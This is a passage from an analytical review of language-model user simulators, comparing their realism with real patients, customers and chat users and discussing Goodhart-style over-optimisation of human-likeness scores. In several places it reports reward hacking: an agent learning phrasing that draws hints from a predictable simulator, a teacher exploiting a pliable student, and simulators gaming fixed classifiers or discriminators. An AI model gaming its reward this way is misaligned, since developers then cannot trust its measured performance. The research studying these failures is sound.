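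As with Synthetic-Persona-Chat, readers who see one sample at a time may not notice this uniformity. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and Huang (2026) asked people to tell GPT-4o's simulated patients from real ones, and their accuracy on the simulated replies was below chance. Experts may not notice the uniformity either. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), experts' first diagnosis was the intended one in 29 of 30 interviews with simulated patients built from detailed profiles, and in 24 of 30 with a simpler simulator. The paper presents this as a sign of better simulation, but patients that easy to diagnose could also be more typical than real ones. The study had no real patients for comparison.

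The models in *The Average Patient* had no extra training for consistency, so its results don't show over-optimisation. They do suggest how a consistency reward could make patients even more alike. If the persona says only that someone is severely depressed, a judge may mark "I've been sleeping fine" as inconsistent, and training would then discourage it. A more detailed persona should reduce this risk. When the researchers gave simulated patients a real person's answers to the questionnaire as private background, their interviews recovered between half and two thirds of the variation in those answers.

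## Simulated users that are easier to serve than real ones

Simulated patients who cheer up too quickly give a misleading picture of real patients, and simulated customers can be too good-natured in the same way. Developers use these customers to test and train AI agents, which look things up and take actions on a person's behalf. If the customer is always clear, patient and well prepared, the agent will seem more capable than it is.

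In Yao and colleagues' τ-bench, the simulator receives a written brief, for example to play a customer who bought a luggage set and wants to exchange it for the same set in red. The agent can't see the brief, but it has the company's policies and tools for reading and changing the company's database. The two exchange messages until the simulator signals that it has finished. A program then checks whether the database is in the expected state.

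The usual simulator, an ordinary chatbot, is a doubtful choice for the part. Developers train chatbots to give complete, well-organised and agreeable answers, while people often write fragments and leave things out. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, tested whether chatbots could stay in the user's role. In each of 2,000 conversations, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. When GPT-4o wrote the user's next message, it avoided answering only 39% of the time. In the other cases it went back to doing the assistant's job. (Some real users would probably guess too, but the researchers had no human figure for this test.)

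Unlike the simulators in the earlier cases, these were chatbots that developers had trained to score higher on a proxy for good assistance, not on a score for simulated users. They were then given the user's role. Their excess politeness is a difference from real users, but it isn't evidence that anyone over-optimised a measure of human-likeness.

Researchers would need to compare versions of one model with more and less assistant training to show that this training causes the gap. Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants make worse simulators, but their evidence is mixed. They fine-tuned two Llama chatbots on real users' messages, and the larger one then predicted such messages less well (a perplexity of 27.25 compared with 18.45, where lower is better). Fine-tuning models with no assistant training worked better at both sizes. Before this fine-tuning, however, the larger chatbot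 predicted users' messages slightly better than the version without assistant training (36.29 compared with 40.86).

### People in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulator with people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States, gave them the briefs for 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, and had them chat with an agent based on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks. Thirty-one language models, including four fine-tuned to simulate users or sound human, then played the same customers with the same agent.

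The researchers compared people and simulators on four dimensions of behaviour:

- communication style, such as the length of messages and the use of polite words
- information, meaning how much the customer reveals and how early
- clarification, which covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty
- reaction to errors, which covers emotional language, accusations and changes of request

Each dimension averages several counts. For a count with value M for the simulator and H for people, the score is

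100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

A simulator that does something either twice or half as often as people scores 67. The score therefore penalises overshoot, unlike the C score or an entailment rate. The overall index in the last row also includes how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent and the agent's success rates match those for people. The "People" column shows how well the three human groups matched one another.

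| Dimension | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Overall index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest overall index of the 31 models. The general-purpose models in the table differ from people most in style. Of people's messages, 29% had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% contained a polite word, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's.

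The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest ones. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers who volunteer information early, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes and rarely show frustration.

Their transcripts illustrate the first two habits. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The person typed just a name and postcode, later wasn't sure which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three. In another task, the agent had trouble finding the right flight booking. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the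 booking, and meanwhile told the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just said was for a different trip.

The evidence about frustration is weaker. People used more accusatory language than the simulators, but on a subset of 50 tasks, emotional words appeared in 1.3% of people's messages and 1.3% of GPT-5-mini's. The researchers also counted these words in all messages, not just those that followed a mistake. They didn't change one habit at a time, so it is unclear how much each habit contributes to the agent's higher success rate.

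Some of the difference in success may come from the scoring rather than from how easy the users are to help. The participants thought 70.6% of the human conversations that τ-bench's program marked as failures had succeeded. A person who accepts a refund to a different card from the one in the brief may leave satisfied, but the database will be in the wrong state. If simulators follow their briefs more literally than people do, they will fail the check less often even if they are no easier to help. The participants were also paid to play a part, much like PersonaChat's crowdworkers, and people with a real flight to change might be more careful or more impatient.

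Newer chatbots seem no harder to serve as simulated users. Phan and colleagues tested three of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, and report that an agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time. They also give 63.6% as the success rate with people. Zhou and colleagues obtained the same figure with the older GPT-5.2 agent, so if Phan and colleagues reused it, part of the larger gap comes from the better agent.

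Simulators also rate the agent generously afterwards. When asked whether the agent seemed human-like, with the options "no", "partially" and "yes", GPT-5.1 gave ratings that averaged 1.11 steps higher than people's. It gave slightly lower ratings than people did, though, for whether the agent had completed the task.

To make the simulator behave more like a person, Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. They tested this prompt on the 50-task subset.

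| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Prompt for realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with polite words | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Overall index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new prompt moved politeness and early disclosure towards the human level. But uncertainty was already close to that level, and the prompt nearly doubled it. The instruction alone caused this overshoot, without any training or selection. The agent's success rates also moved further from its success rates with people. One prompt on 50 tasks can't show that prompting never works, and an automated search for realistic personas might do better than a handwritten prompt.

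### Training on the user's side

Naous and colleagues, working at Microsoft, built UserLM-8B by fine-tuning an open base model on people's messages from about 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT. The model starts from a short summary of what the user wants and has learned to produce a special marker when the conversation is over.

| Test | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
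| Overlap with the words of the summary | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Average likelihood of human authorship, from an AI-text detector | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Ending the chat when the real user did (F1) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9% | 94.0% | – |
| Keeping to the original request | 71.0% | 94.7% | – |

In the three tests that include a figure for real users, UserLM-8B comes much closer to that figure than GPT-4o does. The last two rows have no such figure, so a higher score there doesn't necessarily mean more human behaviour. For example, a real user sometimes accepts a suggestion and drops the original request.

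Naous and colleagues then had simulators ask a GPT-4o assistant for help with 65 maths and programming tasks. The assistant scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. The researchers present the lower score as a more realistic estimate. But no people attempted these tasks, so the experiment shows only that UserLM-8B is harder to serve than GPT-4o playing the user.

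Some of the difficulty of serving UserLM-8B may come from the model's faults. It conveyed about 76% of the information in its instructions, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and added far more requirements that weren't in them. Microsoft warns in its notes on the model that these invented requirements can be incompatible with the task. If an assistant fails because the simulated user asked for two contradictory things, the test was not necessarily realistic.

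Zhou and colleagues found other faults when they used UserLM-8B on τ-bench. It sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. Its messages averaged 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 in people's. It expressed certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% of people's. Its overall index of 62.0 was well below GPT-4o's 71.2, although its reactions to errors were closer to people's than GPT-4o's were.

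These findings don't necessarily contradict the earlier tests. UserLM-8B learned from people chatting with ChatGPT about whatever they liked, using summaries that left out the details, whereas τ-bench gives it a long brief full of names, numbers and conditions. Microsoft says the model will probably need adapting for new tasks, and Naous and colleagues had to add rules to their maths and programming experiment, such as blocking exact repetitions.

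The agent succeeded less often with each of the four specialised simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated briefs, not to greater realism, so a simulator that is harder to serve is not necessarily more human.

Later specialised models have done better on the same benchmark. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that its 8-billion-parameter simulator scored 93.2 for reactions to errors, almost the same as the 93.5 for people. In Phan and colleagues' comparison, every specialised simulator produced a success rate within 10.3 percentage points of the human figure, while the rates from off-the-shelf models were all at least 14.9 points away.

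### Behaving like users and predicting results

A simulator could produce the right success rate for the wrong reasons. For example, a simulated customer might be far more patient than real ones but forget its order number twice as often. If the two errors cancelled out, the simulator would predict the agent's success rate with real customers well, but an agent trained on it would learn to deal with the wrong kind of customer.

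Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, define the two aims separately. For training, they want the simulator to choose its next action in the way real users do. For evaluation, they want

|M(A, U) − M(A, U*)| ≤ ε,

where M is a measure of performance, such as the success rate, A is the agent, U is the population of real users, U* is the simulator and ε is the largest acceptable error. Nothing in this formula requires U* to behave like U.

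To test whether the aims agree in practice, they used five datasets of conversations, on topics from bus timetables to shopping. They reduced each conversation to a sequence of actions, with two possible kinds for the user and two for the agent. For each dataset, they ranked four simulators by how closely they matched the users' behaviour, and again by how closely they reproduced the agent's success rate. They measured behaviour in two ways, which gave 10 comparisons between rankings across the five datasets. The correlation was negative in six of them.

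In one case, the simulator whose action sequences most resembled the real ones misjudged the success rate by 80 percentage points. The simulator whose sequences resembled them least was off by only eight points. But the second simulator ranked first on the other measure of behaviour, which compared how likely each user action was to follow each agent action. The mismatch between resembling real users and estimating the success rate accurately therefore depends partly on how researchers measure resemblance.

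This result is better evidence that the aims can conflict than of how often they do. The researchers tested each dataset's agent with simulators based on the other four datasets, so no simulator was designed for the users it had to match. The formula for determining which conversations had succeeded used weights that Bernard and Balog call somewhat arbitrary. Each ranking also included only four simulators, so a few swaps can turn a positive correlation negative.

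Zhou and colleagues compared the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers, averaging the difference across five levels of task difficulty. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet simulated the customers, the difference was 8.1 percentage points, the same as between groups of people. Yet its overall index was 60.3, lower than UserLM-8B's. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index, but its difference was 11.9 points.

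A developer choosing between two agents may not need their exact success rates. If an easy simulator raises every agent's score by the same amount, the better agent will still score higher. But an agent that is good at drawing information out of vague customers gains no advantage when the simulator provides everything unprompted. Zhou and colleagues had people talk to only one agent, so their study can't show how often an easy simulator ranks agents in the wrong order.

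### What assistants learn from simulated users

Bernard and Balog assume that a simulator for training should behave like real users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether more realistic simulators produce better assistants. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of one small chatbot, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with a different simulated user. Two other models scored the conversations, and the average of their scores was the reward. The scoring rules and training method were the same for every copy.

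All the simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The basic role-player followed instructions to act as a user. A second version began each conversation with a real person's opening message, and a third added varied personas. The fourth also used real openings, but the researchers had fine-tuned it on users' messages, following the approach behind UserLM-8B.

The table shows how the resulting assistants performed. The first two columns of results are scores out of 100 from the models that provided the reward. None of the assistants trained with the "unseen simulator", which is another fine-tuned model based on different conversations. The last column shows the share of quality criteria each assistant met on WildBench, a benchmark of real requests to chatbots.

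| Simulator used in training | Score with the basic role-player | Score with an unseen simulator | WildBench criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | 68.5 | 61.1 | 51.1% |
| Basic role-player | 88.5 | 73.0 | 53.6% |
| Role-player with real openings | 87.6 | 74.7 | 56.6% |
| Role-player with real openings and personas | 87.6 | 76.8 | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 88.7 | 82.8 | 61.5% |

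All four trained assistants look equally good when the basic role-player is the test user. A developer who tested only with that simulator would have no reason to prefer the one fine-tuned on real users. The differences appear only with other test users or real requests.

Suh and colleagues then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing, such as a blog post or personal statement. Each person saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better one each time. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the original chatbot (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%). It also beat the assistant trained with the basic role-player 57.3% of the time (53.4% to 61.1%). That assistant won only 50.6% of its comparisons with the original chatbot (46.5% to 54.9%), which is no better than chance.

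The choice of simulator therefore made a moderate difference to people, at least for a small assistant helping with writing. On WildBench, the two assistants differed most on open-ended work such as creative writing, but did not differ significantly on maths or programming.

However, the experiment with people doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the basic role-player also wrote its own opening messages. On WildBench, real openings account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-percentage-point gap between the basic role-player and the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench may also favour the fine-tuned simulator, because its requests come from the same collection of chats that the researchers used for fine-tuning, though not from the same conversations.

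A larger model didn't solve the problem for role-players. Moving the persona version from a 14-billion-parameter model to a newer one with 32 billion raised its WildBench result only from 57.7% to 59.2%, a gain that was not statistically significant. The fine-tuned simulator's result rose from 61.5% to 64.8% when it went from 14 to 32 billion parameters. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without becoming more like real users, while a larger fine-tuned model learns their behaviour more accurately.

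Training with the basic role-player raised the reward by 20 points but didn't produce an assistant that people preferred. This fits the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation is useless but not harmful. People didn't rate assistants from different stages of training, so the results can't show whether quality rose and then fell. The failure may be due to the models that gave the reward as well as the simulator. Even with the unseen simulator, they scored this assistant 12 points above the original chatbot, yet people saw no improvement.

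*LOGIGEN* (2026) comes closer to showing over-optimisation. It trained agents to handle customer requests and based their reward on the final state of a database rather than a judge's opinion. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer at two settings of temperature, which controls how much the wording varies. The customer was highly predictable at 0.1 and more varied at 1.0.

The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards, and sooner. But its performance deteriorated on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, while the agent trained with the varied customer held up. The researchers call this user-simulator hacking and suggest that an agent can learn phrasing that draws extra hints from a particular simulator. Wan and colleagues' teacher likewise earned its reward by exploiting a pliable student. Another possible explanation for the decline on τ²-bench is that the agent met too few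 kinds of customer in training. Under either explanation, higher training reward came with worse performance on a different test, but that test also used simulated customers, so it did not measure how well the agents would serve real ones.

Phan and colleagues trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user and another with their own simulator, which they had trained on real conversations and rewarded for realistic behaviour such as leaving preferences unstated. They then tested both agents with nine simulators that had not been used to train either one. The agent trained with their simulator scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1.

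This makes it unlikely that the agent had just learned one simulator's habits, but it doesn't show that people would notice the difference, as Suh and colleagues' 12-point gain illustrates. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the agents rank in the same order.

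## Scoring simulators by their distance from human conversation

Zhou and colleagues' index lowers a simulated customer's score for being either more or less polite than people. Bao and colleagues apply the same idea to small talk in Eval4Sim, which uses PersonaChat as the human level. A two-sided score removes the incentive to keep adding persona mentions or agreement. But a developer can still optimise it, and a simulator can match the human level without talking like a person.

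### How Eval4Sim works

Eval4Sim measures adherence to a persona with a search test. It gives a persona description to ColBERT, a search program that ranks texts by similarity of meaning. ColBERT then searches for that speaker's conversation among up to 1,000 others, using only the speaker's own lines. The score is 1 if ColBERT ranks the right conversation first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. For the human conversations in PersonaChat, the average score is close to 1 when there are few other conversations and falls to about 0.35 when there are 1,000. If a simulator's average stays higher, its speakers reveal their personas more readily than people do.

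Let aᵢ be the human average with the i-th number of other conversations, bᵢ the simulator's average, and wᵢ a weight for the spacing between the numbers tested. The similarity is

Σ wᵢaᵢbᵢ / max(Σ wᵢaᵢ², Σ wᵢbᵢ²).

Only a simulator curve identical to the human one scores 1. If the simulator's curve is c times the human curve throughout, the score is c when c is below 1 and 1/c when c is above 1, so curves at 0.8 and 1.25 times the human level both score 0.8.

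For consistency, Eval4Sim tests whether a program can tell that two samples of text come from the same speaker. The program compares how often each sequence of four characters occurs. Half of the pairs consist of the two halves of one speaker's lines, and the others come from different speakers. Bao and colleagues average five measures of the program's performance to get V, and the similarity is

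1 − |V(simulator) − V(human)| / V(human).

Naturalness uses the Dialogue NLI labels. In the March 2026 version, the raw score is

0.6 × coherence + 0.2 × (1 − persona contradictions) + 0.2 × (1 − self-contradictions).

Coherence is the average score across pairs of consecutive turns, where entailment scores 1, neutral 0.5 and contradiction 0. The other terms use the share of comparisons in which a line contradicts one of the speaker's persona facts or last five lines. The raw score then goes into the same formula as V.

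The table gives the similarities from the March version for the ten simulated collections. The overall score is the plain average of the other three.

| Conversations | Adherence | Consistency | Naturalness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0.974 | 0.917 | 0.960 | 0.950 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.983 | 0.877 | 0.953 | 0.938 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.948 | 0.901 | 0.956 | 0.935 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.912 | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.934 |
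| Qwen3 14B | 0.919 | 0.976 | 0.883 | 0.926 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.970 | 0.874 | 0.915 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.918 | 0.867 | 0.947 | 0.911 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.840 | 0.919 | 0.927 | 0.895 |
| Synthetic-Persona-Chat, PersonaChat personas | 0.811 | 0.955 | 0.897 | 0.888 |
| Synthetic-Persona-Chat, new personas | 0.837 | 0.953 | 0.864 | 0.885 |

In the version for the 2026 CIKM conference, which weights the parts of naturalness differently, Qwen3 30B also comes first, with 0.951.

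The chats with new personas show why a two-sided score is useful. In the March version, they have the highest raw naturalness score, 0.828, well above PersonaChat's 0.729. A developer who maximised this score alone would have chosen them, but they come last for similarity because so many of their lines follow from the previous one.

### What Eval4Sim misses

The consistency scores are much less informative than they look. If the program labelled every pair "same speaker", it would find all the matching pairs and be right half the time, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.667. Its c@1, a form of accuracy that gives some credit for leaving a pair undecided, would be 0.500. Many results in the March version are almost exactly these numbers.

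| Conversations | F1 | c@1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "same speaker" | 0.667 | 0.500 | – |
| PersonaChat (human) | 0.662 | 0.495 | 0.442 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.211 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.071 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.577 | 0.605 | 0.611 |

Five of the ten simulated collections have exactly these values for F1 and c@1, and three more are within 0.002 of both. The AUC is the chance that the program gives a matching pair a higher similarity than a non-matching one, so guessing would score 0.5. Only Qwen3 1.7B is above 0.5, and even the human chats are below it.

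An AUC of 0.071 is far too low to be due to chance. It means that two different speakers nearly always looked more alike than two halves of one speaker's lines. This might happen if every simulated speaker opens with a similar greeting and many of the non-matching pairs compare two openings. Whatever the cause, the program is detecting something other than a stable personal style. Differences in AUC account for nearly all of the gap between Gemma 3 1B and people. Because the other measures hardly vary, even an AUC of zero would give a similarity of about 0.84.

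Naturalness has a different weakness, in that it can miss an excess of contradictions between speakers. Let E and C be the shares of consecutive turns labelled entailment and contradiction. Because these and the neutral share add up to 1, coherence equals 0.5 + (E − C)/2, so it depends only on the difference between E and C. People score 0.555, with 15.7% entailment and 4.7% contradiction. A simulator with 25.5% entailment, 60% neutral and 14.5% contradiction would also score 0.555, although its speakers contradict each other about three times as often as people do. The terms for persona contradictions and self-contradictions might not reveal this, because they do not compare one speaker with the other.

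The scale is also generous, because the similarity would still be about 0.63 if every line followed from the one before and nothing else changed. The other casual human dialogues that Bao and colleagues analysed would score about 0.98 if their speakers contradicted themselves and their personas as rarely as PersonaChat's. Qwen3 30B's 0.960 is therefore further from ordinary human variation than it may seem. Eval4Sim has no comparison with other human dialogues for its overall score, and PersonaChat gets 1.000 only because it is compared with itself.

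The search test is more informative. Bao and colleagues designed it partly to catch speakers who keep announcing their personas, with lines such as "As a teacher, I...". But in the two collections that Jandaghi and colleagues built by selection, speakers expressed their personas too weakly by this measure, since ColBERT matched them to their personas less reliably than it matched people to theirs. The speakers' habit of agreeing may have contributed, because someone who claims to share all their partner's interests is hard to identify from a list of interests. Several of the prompted models followed the human curve closely. Selecting smoother conversations can therefore produce both too much agreement and too little persona, and a developer who checked only for excess persona mentions would have missed both problems.

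### Comparing whole populations

A simulator that plays the same typical user every time can still match real users on average. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the range of behaviour in real and simulated populations. It uses 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. Each of 24 simulators received those users' goals and pursued them in conversation with the same assistant.

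A language model then described the user's behaviour in each conversation, covering requests, responses to the assistant, background information, style and the function of each message. Another program turned the descriptions into lists of numbers, which a clustering algorithm sorted into 500 groups. If a group contains 2% of real users and 6% of simulated ones, the simulator overproduces that kind of behaviour.

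Mehri and colleagues use the two directions of KL divergence to distinguish two faults in a simulator. If P is the distribution of people's behaviour and Q is the simulator's, D(P‖Q) is large when the simulator lacks behaviours that people show (low recall), and D(Q‖P) is large when it shows behaviours that are rare in people (low precision). They also report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the divergences of P and Q from their midpoint. This average should never exceed a quarter of D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖P), but it does throughout their results, perhaps because they smoothed the KL figures heavily. The Jensen–Shannon figures are therefore safer to use.

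| Simulated users | Divergence, coding | Divergence, writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| HumanLM-Opinion, a specialised simulator | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8B | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 combined | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8B combined | 0.251 | 0.401 |

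No simulator scores close to the first row. In coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro did not reproduce the terse, businesslike and commanding users, and it added cheerful ones who greet, thank and say goodbye. Many of the simulators resembled one another much more than they resembled people. UserLM-8B scores best on writing, but its training data overlapped with the test data.

To check the groups, Mehri and colleagues showed 15 people 25 sets of three descriptions, two from the same group and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They didn't see the conversations, so this result shows that the groups make sense but not that the descriptions are accurate. The simulations also used a Qwen model as the assistant instead of ChatGPT. Users respond to what an assistant does, so some of the gap may come from that change, which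 did not affect the comparison between real users.

Combining simulators means choosing one at random for each conversation. This helps when they have different faults. If one produces too many brief users and another too many talkative ones, a mixture can be closer to people than either. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 lowered the divergence for coding from 0.246 to 0.226, which is still eight times the figure for real users. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to Gemma 4 31B, which behaved similarly, raised the divergence from 0.297 to 0.346. Mixing only changes how often each kind of conversation occurs, so it cannot add a kind of user that neither simulator plays.

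In a small further test on writing, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters was closer to people before its assistant training than after. This fits Naous and colleagues' view that better assistants make worse simulators, though one small model on one kind of task is too little evidence to confirm it.

### Optimising personas for a classifier

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a system that targets human-likeness by searching for better instructions for the simulator, without retraining it. A language model repeatedly edits a program that writes personas, such as a distracted commuter or a forgetful older customer, and the search favours versions of the program that score highly.

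Half of the target is a classifier's estimate that a conversation came from a person. The classifier sees 19 counts and rates, such as words per message and how often the user asks for clarification, and it learned from real users and the benchmark's default simulator. The paper warns that relying on this classifier alone risks "adversarial drift", in which the personas exploit its blind spots. It therefore adds a score for coverage. Treating each conversation as a point defined by its 19 numbers, let e be the average distance from each human point to the nearest simulated one, plus the average distance from each simulated point to the nearest human one. Coverage is

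max(0, 1 − e / 2d),

where d is the average distance between two human points. Covering only one type of user leaves many human points far from any simulated one, and inventing an unrealistic type adds points far from any human. But coverage ignores frequency. Ten personas of ten different types can score well even if half of all real users belong to one type.

The next table shows results for τ²-bench's retail tasks and for WildChat. Alignment uses Zhou and colleagues' two-sided scores, and the last column shows the part of alignment that covers questions, doubts and certainty.

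| Simulated users | Classifier's estimate | Coverage | Overall alignment | Clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail: default | 0.107 | 0.046 | 35.1 | 35.7 |
| Retail: personas before the search | 0.356 | 0.017 | 39.8 | 38.7 |
| Retail: personas after the search | 0.784 | 0.602 | 76.5 | 70.4 |
| Retail: people | 0.953 | 0.614 | 87.8 | 87.2 |
| WildChat: default | 0.073 | 0.002 | 37.3 | 36.7 |
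| WildChat: personas before the search | 0.542 | 0.005 | 40.4 | 45.9 |
| WildChat: personas after the search | 0.990 | 0.533 | 49.7 | 35.2 |
| WildChat: people | 0.989 | 0.700 | 81.4 | 86.0 |

On the retail tasks, all the scores improved together. On WildChat, the final personas scored as human as real people on the classifier, but their overall alignment was 49.7, compared with 81.4 for people. Their clarification score fell by more than 10 points during the search and ended slightly below the default simulator's. All these scores come from the same 19 features, so the classifier had the information needed to detect the difference. But it was trained only to separate people from the default simulator, so a simulated user that differs from the default in the right direction can be classified as human even if no person behaves that way.

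This is over-optimisation of one part of human-likeness, although overall alignment still rose by nine points. The coverage score probably prevented worse drift. The paper doesn't report a search that used the classifier alone, so we don't know how much the coverage score helped.

Sixteen people read 87 conversations and judged the user to be human in 80.4% of cases with the new retail personas, 80.0% with real people and 46.5% with the default simulator. The new personas came close to the ideal result, which is to be judged human as often as real people are. The test did not include WildChat, where the alignment was much worse.

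The personas also seem useful for training. The researchers trained one agent on conversations with the default simulator and another on the same amount of data from a mixture that included the new personas. In 239 live chats, 36 participants then used the agents for retail and airline tasks. The agent trained on the mixture succeeded 36.4% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the other, and took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, compared with 18.6%. If each agent had about half of the chats, a seven-point difference in success could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for which tasks each agent received, the difference is larger, and the agent trained on the mixture had about twice the odds of success. A language model suggested what the participants might say and how they might behave, so they were not entirely ordinary users.

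### Fixed and retrained judges

Gul and colleagues directly tested the effect of training a simulator to score well on a measure of human-likeness. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on real users' messages, then used reinforcement learning to make it convey every detail of its task. They also rewarded it when a discriminator, a small model trained to tell real users from simulated ones, classified its messages as human.

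With a fixed discriminator, the simulator earned nearly the maximum naturalness reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations and a sample of older ones. In 2020, Song and colleagues had kept their naturalness classifier up to date for much the same reason.

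For the final tests, they trained a fresh discriminator for each simulator and another on conversations from all the simulators. They also used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. The first three columns of figures are average scores for how human the messages seem. The last is the share of conversations that reached 50% on at least one of those three scores.

| Training | Fresh discriminator | General discriminator | Pangram | Passed at least one |
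|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 68.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, no naturalness reward | 6.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 | 42.0% |
| With a fixed discriminator | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 11.3% |
| With a language model rating naturalness from 1 to 5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 13.1 | 14.0% |
| With a retrained discriminator (UserLM-2.0) | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 | 71.8% |
| Real users | 96.4 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 100% |

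Adding a reward for seeming human made the model much easier to recognise as a machine. Its pass rate fell from 42.0% to 11.3% with the other rewards unchanged, which is strong evidence of over-optimisation. Rewarding it for a language model's naturalness ratings lowered the pass rate almost as much. The retrained discriminator avoided the problem and raised the pass rate to 71.8%.

Even so, two of the three judges detected UserLM-2.0 more easily after reinforcement learning than before. The pass rate doesn't show this because a conversation passes if it convinces any one judge. The rewards for completing the task probably caused most of the damage, since the version without a naturalness reward did even worse. But UserLM-2.0 followed its instructions much better than the fine-tuned model, so some loss of naturalness may be acceptable.

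A simulator should aim for a score of 50 from a freshly trained discriminator, even though real users score 96.4. Real users score that high because the discriminators could easily distinguish them from the simulators used in training. If a simulator copied people perfectly, a discriminator trained on it could not tell the two apart and would give both 50. A fixed judge would also give a perfect copy the same score as people, but it might give that score to many simulators that are nothing like people, as happened on WildChat. A judge trained afresh on the finished simulator is therefore a much harder test, provided that it has enough examples and access to the relevant features.

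UserLM-2.0 matched people closely on some simple averages. It repeated 39.0% of the details of its request during a conversation, compared with 38.8% for real users, and 33.0% of its messages contained only repeated information, compared with 33.3%. The fresh discriminator could still recognise it easily. One remaining difference is that it used a median of 59 words per detail, while people used 34.

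Different tests can also rank the same simulator very differently. HumanLM-Opinion was among the three simulators closest to people in Mehri and colleagues' coding comparison, but only 1.4% of its conversations passed any of Gul and colleagues' three judges, the lowest share of any simulator. The tests used different goals and set-ups, but the results probably differ mainly because Mehri and colleagues' descriptions remove most of the wording, which Gul and colleagues' judges rely on. A developer who optimised one of these measures could use the other as a held-out check.

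### More human than people

Another way to reward human-likeness is to have a judge compare each simulated reply with the real one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*. Their judge, a large Qwen model, read a person's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one simulated. It gave a score s from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the simulated reply is). In early experiments, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge considered substantially more human than the real ones. The researchers therefore capped the reward:

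r = (min{s, 5} − 1) / 6.

The cap removes the incentive to score above 5, but a score of 4 already means the judge can't tell the replies apart. Because a 4 earns 0.50 and a 5 earns 0.67, the simulator still gains by seeming slightly more human than the person it imitates. A two-sided reward would remove that gain by peaking at 4.

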